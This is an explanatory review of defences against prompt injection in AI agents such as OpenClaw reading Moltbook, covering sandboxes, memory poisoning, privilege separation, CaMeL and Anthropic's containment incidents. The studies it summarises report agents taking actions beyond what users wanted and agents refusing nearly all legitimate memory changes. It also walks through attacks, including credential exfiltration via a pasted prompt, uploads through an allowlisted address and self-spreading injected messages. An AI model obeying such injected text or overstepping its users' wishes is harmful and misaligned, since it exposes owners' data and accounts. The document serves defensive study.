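Zhang, Wei and colleagues describe the sandbox as a container whose file changes disappear when the session ends. They think this design guarantees the zero result, and ran only enough trials to confirm that the sandbox worked. The result therefore applies to sandboxes that keep the agent's changes away from its real instruction file, which not all sandboxes do.

OpenClaw's *Workspace access* lists three settings. By default, a sandboxed agent works in a separate folder and cannot see its real workspace. A second setting lets it read the real workspace but not change it. The third lets it read and change the real workspace, so an injected message could end up in the real instruction file and be read again in the next session. The researchers do not say which setting they used and report no test with a writable workspace. Some owners may choose the writable setting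 without thinking about it, because OpenClaw's example configurations for sandboxes on remote machines use it.

The default setting does not quite match the paper's description either. The separate folder is stored on the owner's disk. According to OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend*, one container normally serves all of an agent's sessions, so a file the agent changes in one session can persist into later ones. The protection comes from keeping that file separate from the one OpenClaw loads at startup. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* adds that sandboxed sessions other than the main one can have their own workspaces. If OpenClaw loaded startup instructions from one of those workspaces, it could reload a message saved there.

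Some sandboxes keep the agent's files on purpose. According to NVIDIA's documentation for NemoClaw, the agent's workspace files remain until the owner destroys the sandbox. Such a sandbox can protect the rest of the computer, but an injected instruction could persist inside it.

The zero also doesn't cover harm within a single session. The researchers checked whether the agent took the harmful action after a restart and whether it passed the instructions on in a new conversation, so both tests depended on the saved file. An agent that obeys a message immediately doesn't need a saved copy. The sandbox would still limit the agent's tools, but the Gateway delivers the agent's replies from outside the sandbox, so the agent could repeat the message to others in the same conversation. Discarding file changes would probably not have stopped Morris II, which spread without changing the assistants'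 instructions.

Finally, an agent that cannot run its tools would also score zero. The paper does not report whether the sandboxed agents could still do useful work. In the version OpenClaw documented in July, sandboxed tools fail if the owner hasn't first built the container image, the package of software that the container runs. The researchers' explanation is more likely than a faulty set-up, but giving the agents a few ordinary tasks would have settled the question.

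### Other tests of saved instructions

A sandbox that keeps changes out of an agent's workspace also limits what the agent can remember. Other tests from 2026 show how much harm saved text can do and how hard it is to block only the harmful changes.

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a live OpenClaw agent connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the files on a Mac Mini. They tried attacks aimed at 12 kinds of harm, including leaks of private data, financial losses and deleted files. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

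The four models took the harmful action in an average of 24.6% of trials with clean files. False entries in the agent's memory raised this to 74.4%, and changes to the files describing its persona, owner and rules raised it to 64.3%. A false memory could, for example, make an unauthorised payment look routine. False memories raised the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, from 10% to 44%.

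These rates do not show how often a forum post would get into an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues sent the text to the agent over Telegram, the kind of channel an owner uses. An agent has more reason to save a request that seems to come from its owner.

The researchers also tested an instruction telling the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or persona files. It resembles the strongest warning in the AgentWorm tests, but it had a much larger effect:

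| Change the agent was asked to make | Accepted without the instruction | Accepted with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 87% | 5% |
| Legitimate | 100% | 6% |

The agents refused almost every change, including useful ones such as saving a contact's details. They did not get better at recognising attacks. An owner could still approve the useful changes, but would have to review everything the agent wanted to remember.

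In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a test that was closer to an agent's visit to Moltbook. The attacker controlled only outside content, such as emails and forum posts, which the agent read during a legitimate task. A new session then started with the saved workspace but no conversation history, and the user asked for something harmless. Text saved in the first session produced the result the attacker wanted in 372 of 480 trials (78%).

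Some agents read the hostile content on a schedule, as they would during a heartbeat, and others read it at the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack succeeded in about 78% of the scheduled trials and 83% of the user-requested ones, so in these scenarios an unattended agent was about as vulnerable as one working on a request.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how a saved note can act as an instruction. The researchers put a harmless writing convention in the agent's memory, asking it to include a short risk review in its work. The agent added the review in 14 of 30 tasks, although the user had not asked for one. It never added one when the user's request contradicted the note. When a second saved note discouraged unrequested additions, the agent added the review in four tasks.

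Ma and colleagues propose a defence that lets an agent save outside claims but keeps them from guiding its actions until a separate process has checked them. This reduced successful attacks to 6 of 480, and the agents still completed the user's task in 458 trials. The defence depends on separating the part that reads from the part that acts, which the prototype does with separate contexts and tool permissions rather than operating-system restrictions. The result therefore provides little evidence of how the defence would withstand an attack on the software itself.

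Saved text can also stop an agent from doing ordinary work. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes a false rule in OpenClaw's memory that made the agent refuse to write a simple C++ program. This single demonstration does not show how often such an attack works.

### From success rate to spread

Zhang, Wei and colleagues estimate how fast their message could spread by calculating how many new infections one infected agent causes in each cycle. They multiply the number of agents it contacts by the attack success rate. With five contacts and the average success rate of 63%, this gives 5 × 0.63 = 3.15 new infections. The figure is 4.20 for the most compliant model and 2.00 for the most resistant. It would be zero if every agent used the sandbox and the attack success rate there stayed at zero.

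At 3.15 new infections per cycle, one infected agent becomes about four after one cycle, 17 after two and 71 after three. Growth slows as fewer uninfected agents remain. The researchers applied the model to 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations in April. They assumed that owners clean 5% of infected agents each cycle and that cleaned agents can be reinfected. Between 95% and 97% of agents would then be infected at any time, depending on the model. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents each cycle, between 37% and 58% would be infected.

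The success rates come from experiments, but most of the other inputs are assumptions. Nobody measured the figure of five contacts. A cycle has no fixed length, so the projection does not show whether an outbreak would take hours or months. It also assumes that all agents are equally well connected and run OpenClaw with its default settings.

The projection also assumes that the message works equally well at every step. In some tests it grew weaker as models reworded it, and chains of infection averaged 3.0 to 4.8 steps out of a possible five. The trials allowed conversations of up to eight turns, which are more likely in a chat channel than on a forum where an agent reads a post once. The researchers acknowledge that busy channels, moderation and people who notice something odd would slow a real outbreak.

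In the same model, suppose that 90% of agents had a sandbox that always worked. An infected agent would then cause about 0.3 new infections per cycle. If owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, each would stay infected for about 20 cycles and cause about six new infections in that time, so the message would keep spreading among agents without a sandbox. If owners cleaned half of the infected agents per cycle, the outbreak would die out.

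### How many owners use the sandbox?

To find out how many owners use these controls, Zhang, Wei and colleagues searched GitHub on 27 April 2026 for public OpenClaw configuration files. They found 104 files and could analyse 82. None of the 36 backups of users' configurations or the 14 files from active deployments had the sandbox on or restricted commands.

The Gateway required authentication in 29 of the 36 backups. Authentication controls who can connect to the agent, but it does not protect against a hostile message in a channel the agent is already allowed to read.

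Because the sample is small, as many as 10% of all such configurations could have the sandbox on, even if the 36 backups were a random selection. For the 14 active deployments, the figure could be as high as 23%. People who publish their configuration files may also differ from other owners. Some owners may run all of OpenClaw on a separate virtual machine, as Bau Lab did, which OpenClaw's sandbox setting would not show.

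The researchers may also have counted the wrong setting. They report looking for `tools.sandbox`, whose settings determine which tools an agent may use once it is in a sandbox. According to OpenClaw's documentation from 19 April, eight days before the search, `agents.defaults.sandbox` controls the sandbox itself, and its `mode` value determines which sessions run inside. An owner can also set this separately for each agent.

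If the search covered only `tools.sandbox`, it would have missed owners who had turned the sandbox on through the documented setting. The paper also uses the name `tools.sandbox` in its defence tests. The sandbox was probably running in those tests, since agents without it saved the message in most trials, so the name may be shorthand. Searching the same files for the documented setting could settle the question.

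Adoption is probably low in any case, because the sandbox is off by default. OpenClaw's documentation listed it as off by default in July and still did in October. If a configuration file doesn't mention the sandbox, the agent's tools therefore normally run directly on the owner's computer. The count supports the view that few owners had changed the default by April, but not the paper's stronger claim that nobody had.

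### Why owners leave the controls off

To turn on the sandbox with the standard set-up, the owner needs container software and has to build the image. According to OpenClaw, package installs will fail if the network is closed. The default image also lacks Node, a program that some skills need. An owner can mistake these failures for faults in the agent.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues found 14 GitHub reports of failures in OpenClaw's system for approving commands. One owner was spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. Another reported that a security setting had no effect. In a third case, permanently approving one harmless command also approved the program that runs commands, so the restriction no longer worked. These reports are about approvals, not the sandbox, but they show why an owner might give up on security settings altogether.

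People who start from someone else's set-up may never come across the controls. The researchers examined 393 templates for an agent's persona file in two large community collections. More than half contained no security instructions, and neither collection included an OpenClaw configuration file, where an owner turns on the sandbox. The paper reports in one passage that fewer than five templates warned the agent against changing its own files, but in another that none did.

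*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes three obstacles for owners without technical training. These owners may not understand the risk, may not know which steps would reduce it, and may be unable to carry out those steps. The argument is plausible, but it draws on earlier research into security software, not on a survey of OpenClaw users. Zheng and colleagues offer a skill that checks an owner's settings and guides them through repairs. It could help with all three obstacles, though the owner would have to trust one more skill.

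Zhang, Wei and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default, so that owners are protected unless they turn it off. This would help people who never look at the settings. It would also break tasks that need the network or the owner's files, so some owners would turn it off. OpenClaw could reduce that problem by including a ready-made sandbox image and asking during installation which folders and sites the agent needs.

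OpenClaw now lets an administrator require the sandbox for sessions started by particular groups of people, such as guests. In these sessions, the agent cannot run commands outside the sandbox, and OpenClaw blocks tools if the sandbox is unavailable. OpenClaw also gives these sessions read-only access to the agent's real workspace, even if the owner has set it to writable. This closes the gap that a writable workspace leaves, but only where the administrator has set the requirement. If an owner uses OpenClaw alone and keeps the defaults, the agent still reads Moltbook with no sandbox around its tools.

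## Splitting the agent that reads from the agent that acts

A sandbox limits what an agent's tools can reach, but the model may still read a stranger's post and then choose the next tool call. Developers can add a second boundary by having one model read the untrusted text without access to dangerous tools, while another uses those tools without seeing the text. Security engineers call this privilege separation. How much it protects depends on what the first model may pass to the second.

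### From shared computers to paired models

The principle is older than language models. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out rules for protecting information on shared computers. AI Engineer, a conference series for developers, sums them up as checking every access, refusing anything that hasn't been permitted, and granting only the authority a task needs. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* sets a related limit for browser code, which may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

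Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applied the idea to language models. A privileged model takes the owner's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between them. If the owner wants a summary of an email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a variable name. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable, the quarantined model writes one, and the controller shows it to the owner. The privileged model receives only the variable names, not the text of the email or the summary.

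Willison's strictest rule is that free text from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged one, because a summary from a hijacked model can carry the injection. He allows an exception for answers from a fixed list, such as a category, since the controller can check them. He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake in the controller can undo the protection.

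### Two agents in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, built a looser version of this design at the security company Trend Micro and measured how many attacks it stopped. Their pipeline handles email in four steps:

1. A reader agent receives the original emails. Its only tool stores a summary, so it cannot send anything.
2. The reader writes the summary as JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields hold the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.
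3. A short program searches the summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases.
4. An actor agent fetches the summary. It can send email, but it never receives the original message.

In the tests, the program in the third step only logged what it found and let every summary through, because Cheng and Tsao wanted to count how many injections got past the reader. They advise anyone using the design to reject or clean flagged summaries.

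The attacks came from a public contest that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues ran (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025), in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts against a simulated email assistant. The assistant's user asked it to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them, and the attacker's email had to make it send an unauthorised message. In the hardest of four levels, that message also had to contain a confidential budget figure.

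Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different emails that had succeeded in the contest's main phase and tried them on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. Only 649 (2.83%) worked. They then ran those 649 against three versions of the defence:

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 of 649 | 100% |
| Single agent writing JSON | 92 of 649 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-text summary | 2 of 649 | 0.31% |
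| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 of 649 | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from separating the agents. A single agent that writes JSON still has the email tool, so a persuasive email can make it send a message. That version did worst on the attempts to steal the budget figure, where 49 of 173 succeeded. Neither two-agent version leaked the figure.

The difference between two successes and none is too small to attribute to the JSON format. The first row is 100% because the researchers kept only attacks that had just worked. A model's output varies between runs, so some of the 649 would probably have failed on a second try without any defence, but the paper doesn't report rerunning them. The researchers also didn't try the other 22,250 emails on the pipeline.

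The 2.83% rate for an undefended agent is surprisingly low. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks on GPT-5 mini, 47% succeeded. Cheng and Tsao attribute the low rate to better training of newer models, but that cannot explain why the same model did so much worse in the other test. The two teams may have used different selections of attacks, and OpenClaw's own prompts and filters may have helped.

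### Why injections reached the summaries

Some trace of the injection appeared in 63.7% of the reader's summaries, or about 413 of 649. The reader did not necessarily obey the injection in all of these cases, because an accurate summary of an email that demands a message to some address will mention the demand, and often the address. The checking program looks for addresses, so it would flag a summary that included one even if the reader had only reported the demand.

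Few of these traces became actions, because an attack now had to work on two models in turn. The first model could not send email, whatever it read. The second received a short report that somebody had asked for a message to be sent, without the false urgency or fake commands that had made the original persuasive. Cheng and Tsao give this loss of context as the main reason so few traces led to actions. The attackers had also written their emails for a single assistant, so they had no reason to make them work after being summarized.

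The defence is only partly structural, though the paper calls it structural. OpenClaw prevents the reader from sending email, but the actor still has the email tool, and nothing forces it to ignore a request in the summary. By Willison's 2023 standard, the pipeline breaks the most important rule because free text passes from the quarantined side to the privileged one. The "action items" field is a natural place for an attacker's request to appear.

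Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed for their pipeline, and results on fixed attacks can be misleading. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attacks as they went. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. Those defences relied largely on prompts, training and filters. An injected prompt cannot give the reading agent an email tool, but an attacker could search for a request that survives summarising and persuades the acting agent.

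The paper does not report how much the defense interferes with useful work. Its benchmark could not have measured this, because its users only wanted summaries and answers, so every email the assistant sent was an attack. An actor that never sent anything would have scored perfectly. A real owner might want the agent to answer a colleague's question or confirm a meeting, and the actor would then have to act on what the summary contains. If the check blocked summaries, it could also disrupt legitimate work, since many ordinary emails contain an address.

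OpenClaw's documentation recommends a similar arrangement, in which a reader agent without tools summarises untrusted content for the main agent. But agents in OpenClaw can message one another by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair. A reader without an email tool could still pass an injection to any other agent the owner runs, unless the owner restricts messaging between them.

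### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it also fixes a flaw in his own 2023 design. Suppose an owner asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. In Willison's design, the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though it never read the attacker's text.

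In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the owner's request into a short program before the system opens any untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a security policy. For example, a policy may allow emails only to trusted recipients. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter would block the message or ask the owner to approve it.

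Take an owner who asks an agent to summarise a forum thread and email the result to them. Simplified, the program might look like this:

```
thread  = read_thread("weekly-tips")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this thread", thread)
send_email(to=owner_address, body=summary)
```

Suppose one post in the thread contains instructions for agents to send the summary to a stranger and attach the owner's calendar. The quarantined model reads the post and may follow the instructions completely, but it can only produce text, which the interpreter stores as `summary`. The recipient was set in the program before the system fetched the thread. The program has no line that opens the calendar, and the post cannot add one.

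The post can still change the content of the email. It could make the summary leave out a warning, invent a consensus or include a link to a malicious site. The owner might believe the summary or click the link even if CaMeL worked as designed. The injected text could also affect another of the owner's agents that later reads the mailbox, because it would arrive in a message from a familiar sender.

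Given the same request, the OpenClaw pipeline's actor would read the summary and then fill in the recipient, so the email would go to the right address only if the model ignored any injected instructions that leaked into the summary. The owner could remove that risk without CaMeL by giving the actor an email tool that can send only to the owner.

CaMeL needs its tracking when a legitimate recipient comes from the thread. If the owner asks the agent to email whoever started the thread, the address comes from a stranger's post, and the policy determines whether the agent may use it. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody must write and maintain these policies, and that people asked for approval too often may start approving everything.

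### Later tests of CaMeL

A program written in advance suits a summary, but many tasks depend on what the agent finds. *Trident* (2026) compares several defences on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, Slack and travel accounts, and most of them let an agent plan ahead. ReplanInject has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on untrusted content, as when a user asks the agent to deal with the requests in a caterer's email. These are the results for GPT-4.1 under attack:

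| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeding | ReplanInject tasks completed | ReplanInject attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Trident, all requests approved | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it also left most tasks unfinished. Without attacks, it completed 42.3% of AgentDojo tasks, against 82.5% for an undefended agent. It finished the task in only 116 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 runs, the policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the program needed. Each run also cost nearly five times as much as an undefended one, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

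Trident's developers designed ReplanInject to test the kind of task Trident handles, so the comparison favours it. Trident uses a third model to write security policies and lets the planner learn a limited amount from untrusted text. The planner can ask the quarantined model questions with a fixed set of answers, and software counts the bits of information in each answer. Three yes-or-no answers, for example, carry three bits, so an attacker who controlled all of them could choose among at most 2³ = 8 courses of action.

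This limit is loose in practice. The median ReplanInject run used between 19 and 26 bits, depending on the model, and 19 bits allow about 524,000 combinations. The developers also set the limits too high to affect the main results, and they attribute those results to the hidden text, the policies and human review. No ReplanInject attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. But Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and no user is available to respond when an agent runs on an unattended heartbeat.

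When an owner tells an agent to visit Moltbook and take part, most of the agent's plan depends on the posts it finds there. CaMeL could write a program that reads new posts and drafts a reply to each, but it could not plan for a thread that required a different action. *Trident* argues that no policy can always separate the user's wishes from an attacker's when the user asks an agent to do what a message says.

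Attackers can also exploit a fixed plan without changing it. For example, a plan may tell the agent to text its owner if a thread mentions an outage, and an attacker can trigger that text with a false post. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and shows that agents that operate a computer through its screen need extra protection against it, since a deceptive page could lead them to a malicious website.

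Other attacks supply false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that, in tests with GPT-5.2, they succeeded 49.1% of the time without an added defence. Separating the two models, as CaMeL does, reduced this to 25.0%, and adding CaMeL's data-flow policies lowered it only to 23.1%. In some cases the quarantined model extracted the wrong value from misleadingly formatted text. A forum post could similarly make a stranger's words look like another author's.

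CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one protected agent instructs another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three CaMeL agents to fetch information about job applicants and send a summary to a colleague. An injection in the database reached the coordinating agent as untrusted data and did not change its plan. But the coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as its user's request and added an email to an outside address.

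The researchers propose sending instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing text from a tool. They tested it with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the new protocol. The 12.9% is an average of rates that ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5.

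The defenses reduced task completion less for stronger models. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the new protocol lowered it by another 3.2. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, those reductions were 13.4 points and less than one point. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied only agents that take orders from a coordinator. The protocol works only if both agents use it, and an owner cannot require that of a stranger's agent on Moltbook.

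### The Rule of Two and an agent that remembers

Most owners are unlikely to write an interpreter, but they can decide which permissions to combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

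If an agent needs all three, a person or an equally reliable check should approve its actions. An email assistant, for example, could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to the real mailbox, or wait for approval before writing to anyone new.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful actions other than theft. Willison welcomed this but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any system that matters to the user, so an agent without that property should be able to change things only in an isolated environment. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

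An agent on a forum has to read posts, remember some of what it reads, and reply. Reading and replying use two of the properties, so the rule doesn't allow the agent to access the owner's private data as well. An owner can comply by running a separate forum agent, but that agent could not use the owner's calendar or past work to answer a post.

Memory is harder to fit into the rule, because the limit applies to a single session and memory carries over to later ones. An agent could read a hostile post on Monday, without access to private data, and save a line from it. On Tuesday it could open the owner's mailbox and read nothing new from strangers. Each session would appear to satisfy the rule, but the saved line would bring the attacker's text into the second one.

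Palo Alto Networks warns that an attacker could split an instruction into harmless-looking fragments for the agent to save and combine later. The simpler pattern usually worked in the ZoneClaw tests. To apply the rule properly, an owner would have to treat notes from forum visits as untrusted input in every later session, or keep them where only the forum agent can load them.

Meta acknowledges that some uses do not fit, including background processes where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. A heartbeat is one such process. But Meta allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a session. An agent could visit Moltbook and later open the owner's files, but before opening them it would have to permanently lose the ability to communicate externally or change anything. It could then use what it had read on the forum to answer the owner's questions about the files, but it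 could not edit the files or post about them.

### A quarantined reader for Moltbook

The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues for agents that cross organisational boundaries uses Moltbook as an example. A company's agent collects posts for market research, and some of the posts contain instructions for AI readers. In the protected version, software first separates the visible text from hidden tagged sections and flags likely injections. A quarantined agent with no permission to act then paraphrases the posts for the rest of the system. Before using the system, the company also attacks it to find weaknesses in these controls.

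Reid and colleagues conclude that a successful injection cannot trigger further actions or spread. This is true of the quarantined agent, but too strong if an agent with tools reads the paraphrase. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a post, including any request in it, and in the OpenClaw tests the reader's summaries contained traces of most injections. Elsewhere, the framework says only that paraphrasing "can disrupt" the spread of an attack, and it reports no test of the Moltbook arrangement.

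For systems that one organisation controls, the framework also recommends planning in code, as CaMeL does, and giving agents placeholders instead of real data. A trusted program fills in the real value only after checking that the agent may send it to the intended destination. For example, a forum agent could draft a reply containing a placeholder for its owner's employer, and the program would not fill it in on a public page. Placeholders protect only facts that the agent has never seen in plain text.

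A company can install a quarantined reader without anyone else's cooperation. Tracking where text came from is harder once the text leaves the company, because other organisations' systems have to preserve its labels. The framework leaves that job to shared infrastructure, but much of this does not yet exist for agents on the open internet. If a company's agent posts a summary on Moltbook and a partner's agent quotes it back, the company's software cannot reliably tell which words a stranger added, so it has to treat the whole post as untrusted.

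## How Anthropic isolates Claude, and what got through

Anthropic sells three products in which Claude can run code: the chat service claude.ai, the coding agent Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. *How we contain Claude across products*, published on 25 May 2026, explains how Anthropic isolates each one and describes several attacks that got past the limits. Anthropic modified the page on 18 October but kept its opening and section headings.

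All three products can read text from strangers while they have access to a user's files or accounts, though none was built for a forum like Moltbook. Willison (2026) complains that developers rarely document sandboxes well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them, and he welcomes Anthropic's account as an exception. But Anthropic is describing its own products. It chose which incidents to include, and it does not report how many attacks the limits stopped.

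### From asking permission to setting boundaries

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. This seemed reasonable because most users were developers who could understand the commands. But users approved about 93% of the requests, and within weeks of the launch Anthropic noticed that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. It calls this problem approval fatigue.

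Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even a careful user would approve most requests, and the 93% figure does not prove that users were careless. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that users approved, which Anthropic doesn't give. The explanation is still plausible, and at least one OpenClaw owner went back to an older version because approvals took so much time.

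Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's restrictions. Commands inside it can read files but change only those in the project folder, and they have no network access by default. Claude Code no longer has to ask permission for each command that stays within these limits, and the number of permission requests fell by 84%. That figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

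Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. Anthropic thinks they have stopped checking each step and instead intervene when the agent goes off track. It expects this kind of supervision to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

Another option is to have a model approve commands. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier, which sorts commands into acceptable and risky ones. It stops about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because it misses the other overeager actions, Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. The 83% figure is only for overeager actions, and the classifier might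 do better or worse against instructions planted by an attacker.

### Three designs for three kinds of user

The table compares the designs as they stood in May 2026.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The user's computer, with operating-system restrictions | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
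| What the design protects | The user's computer, Anthropic's servers and other customers | Files outside the project folder, against changes; the network | Files outside the chosen folder, and credentials on the computer |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace and no direct access to the user's files | Users must still judge some requests | Slower start-up, and security software cannot see inside |
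| What stays exposed | Material in the session and any connected services | The project folder, other readable files and approved sites | The chosen folder, connected services and approved sites |

The claude.ai container uses gVisor, which adds a layer between the container's programs and the server's kernel. Anthropic deletes the container's files when the session ends. The code never runs on the user's computer, so an injected instruction cannot use it to search the user's disk. Most of the security work before launch went into protecting Anthropic's servers and isolating customers from one another, which any company that runs strangers' code has to do.

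Claude Code would be much less useful without access to the developer's files, command line and network, so its sandbox leaves more exposed. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command can by default read almost any file on the computer but change only those in the project folder. To stop commands from reading saved credentials, a user has to block access to the folders that hold them.

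The sandbox also covers only commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files have separate permissions. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude can ask the user for permission to run it outside, and the user may again approve without paying attention. Users can turn this exception off.

Anthropic argues that file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private file it can read, and one that could change any file could tamper with the system to give itself network access.

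Cowork is for people who may not understand commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgement. The user chooses a folder to share with the virtual machine and decides whether Claude can only read it, edit it without deleting anything, or both edit and delete. Credentials stay in the password store on the user's computer.

The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, which sends the context to the model and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic saw this as an advantage because no process outside the virtual machine could let a command bypass the restrictions. Claude Code has such a process outside its sandbox, and a persuasive injection or a tired user might get it to let a command through.

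However, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code Claude runs. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude's file tools and web requests now run directly on the user's computer, where the application's own permission rules limit them. A flaw in those rules would matter more than when everything ran inside the virtual machine.

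### A prompt passed on by a colleague

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's own staff by emailing an employee a prompt and asking them to run it in Claude Code, as a colleague might. The prompt looked like routine instructions for a task, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

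This is a direct prompt injection because the instructions came from the user, so training a model to distrust web pages and forum posts does not help much. Anthropic explains that the model's defences rely on what the user wants, and the user had apparently asked for every step. It adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

The 96% rate shows that Claude's compliance was not a fluke, but it comes from one prompt, so it is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in general. Anthropic does not name the model or report how many other employees the researcher tried to deceive.

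Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, either file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach or an egress control that blocks the outgoing request. But Claude Code's sandbox, as documented in May, would have let a command read the credentials unless the user had blocked that folder. It would have stopped the request to a new address and asked the user for permission, but the user was the person who had just accepted the colleague's prompt. An administrator can remove that choice by setting Claude Code to refuse every address the organisation has not approved.

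The prompt created a second risk when staff posted it in the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The prompt had previously needed a person to paste it into Claude Code, but now it could reach other agents as ordinary content.

Anthropic added a canary string to the thread, a distinctive piece of text that would show an agent had picked up the message if it appeared elsewhere. Anthropic does not report that any agent acted on the prompt. Still, the incident brought Moltbook's basic problem into a private workplace, because people were writing for one another on a platform that agents also read. Keeping strangers out would not have helped, since an employee wrote the post to discuss security. Anthropic warns that the tools people use to investigate attacks can also expose agents to them.

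### Files sent to an approved address

A different attack got files out of Cowork without breaking its sandbox. Cowork had an allowlist of addresses it could contact, which had to include Anthropic's service because Cowork needs it to reach Claude. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's shared folder could exploit this. Claude followed hidden instructions in the file and uploaded other files from the folder to an Anthropic account the attacker controlled.

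The egress proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. The proxy worked as designed, but Anthropic had wrongly assumed that every use of an approved address was acceptable. Permission to contact Claude also allowed uploads to anybody's Anthropic account. Anthropic now treats each address on an allowlist as permission for everything an agent can do there.

To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that inspects requests to its service and passes only those with the session's own token, a temporary credential that Cowork issues. Claude can still contact the service, but not with another account's credentials. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from any other program's.

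An egress control can therefore check several things:

- where a request is going;
- whose account it uses;
- what it asks the receiving service to do.

Claude Code's standard proxy checks only the name of the destination and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to get around this filter, and that approving a large site such as GitHub can allow stolen data to be sent out through it. Organisations that need more protection can install a proxy that decrypts and examines requests, but this takes more work to set up and gives another program access to their data.

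An allowlist containing only Moltbook has the same weakness as Cowork's original list, since it lets an agent publish posts as well as read them. An owner who wants an agent only to read could have the proxy allow requests that fetch posts and reject those that publish anything.

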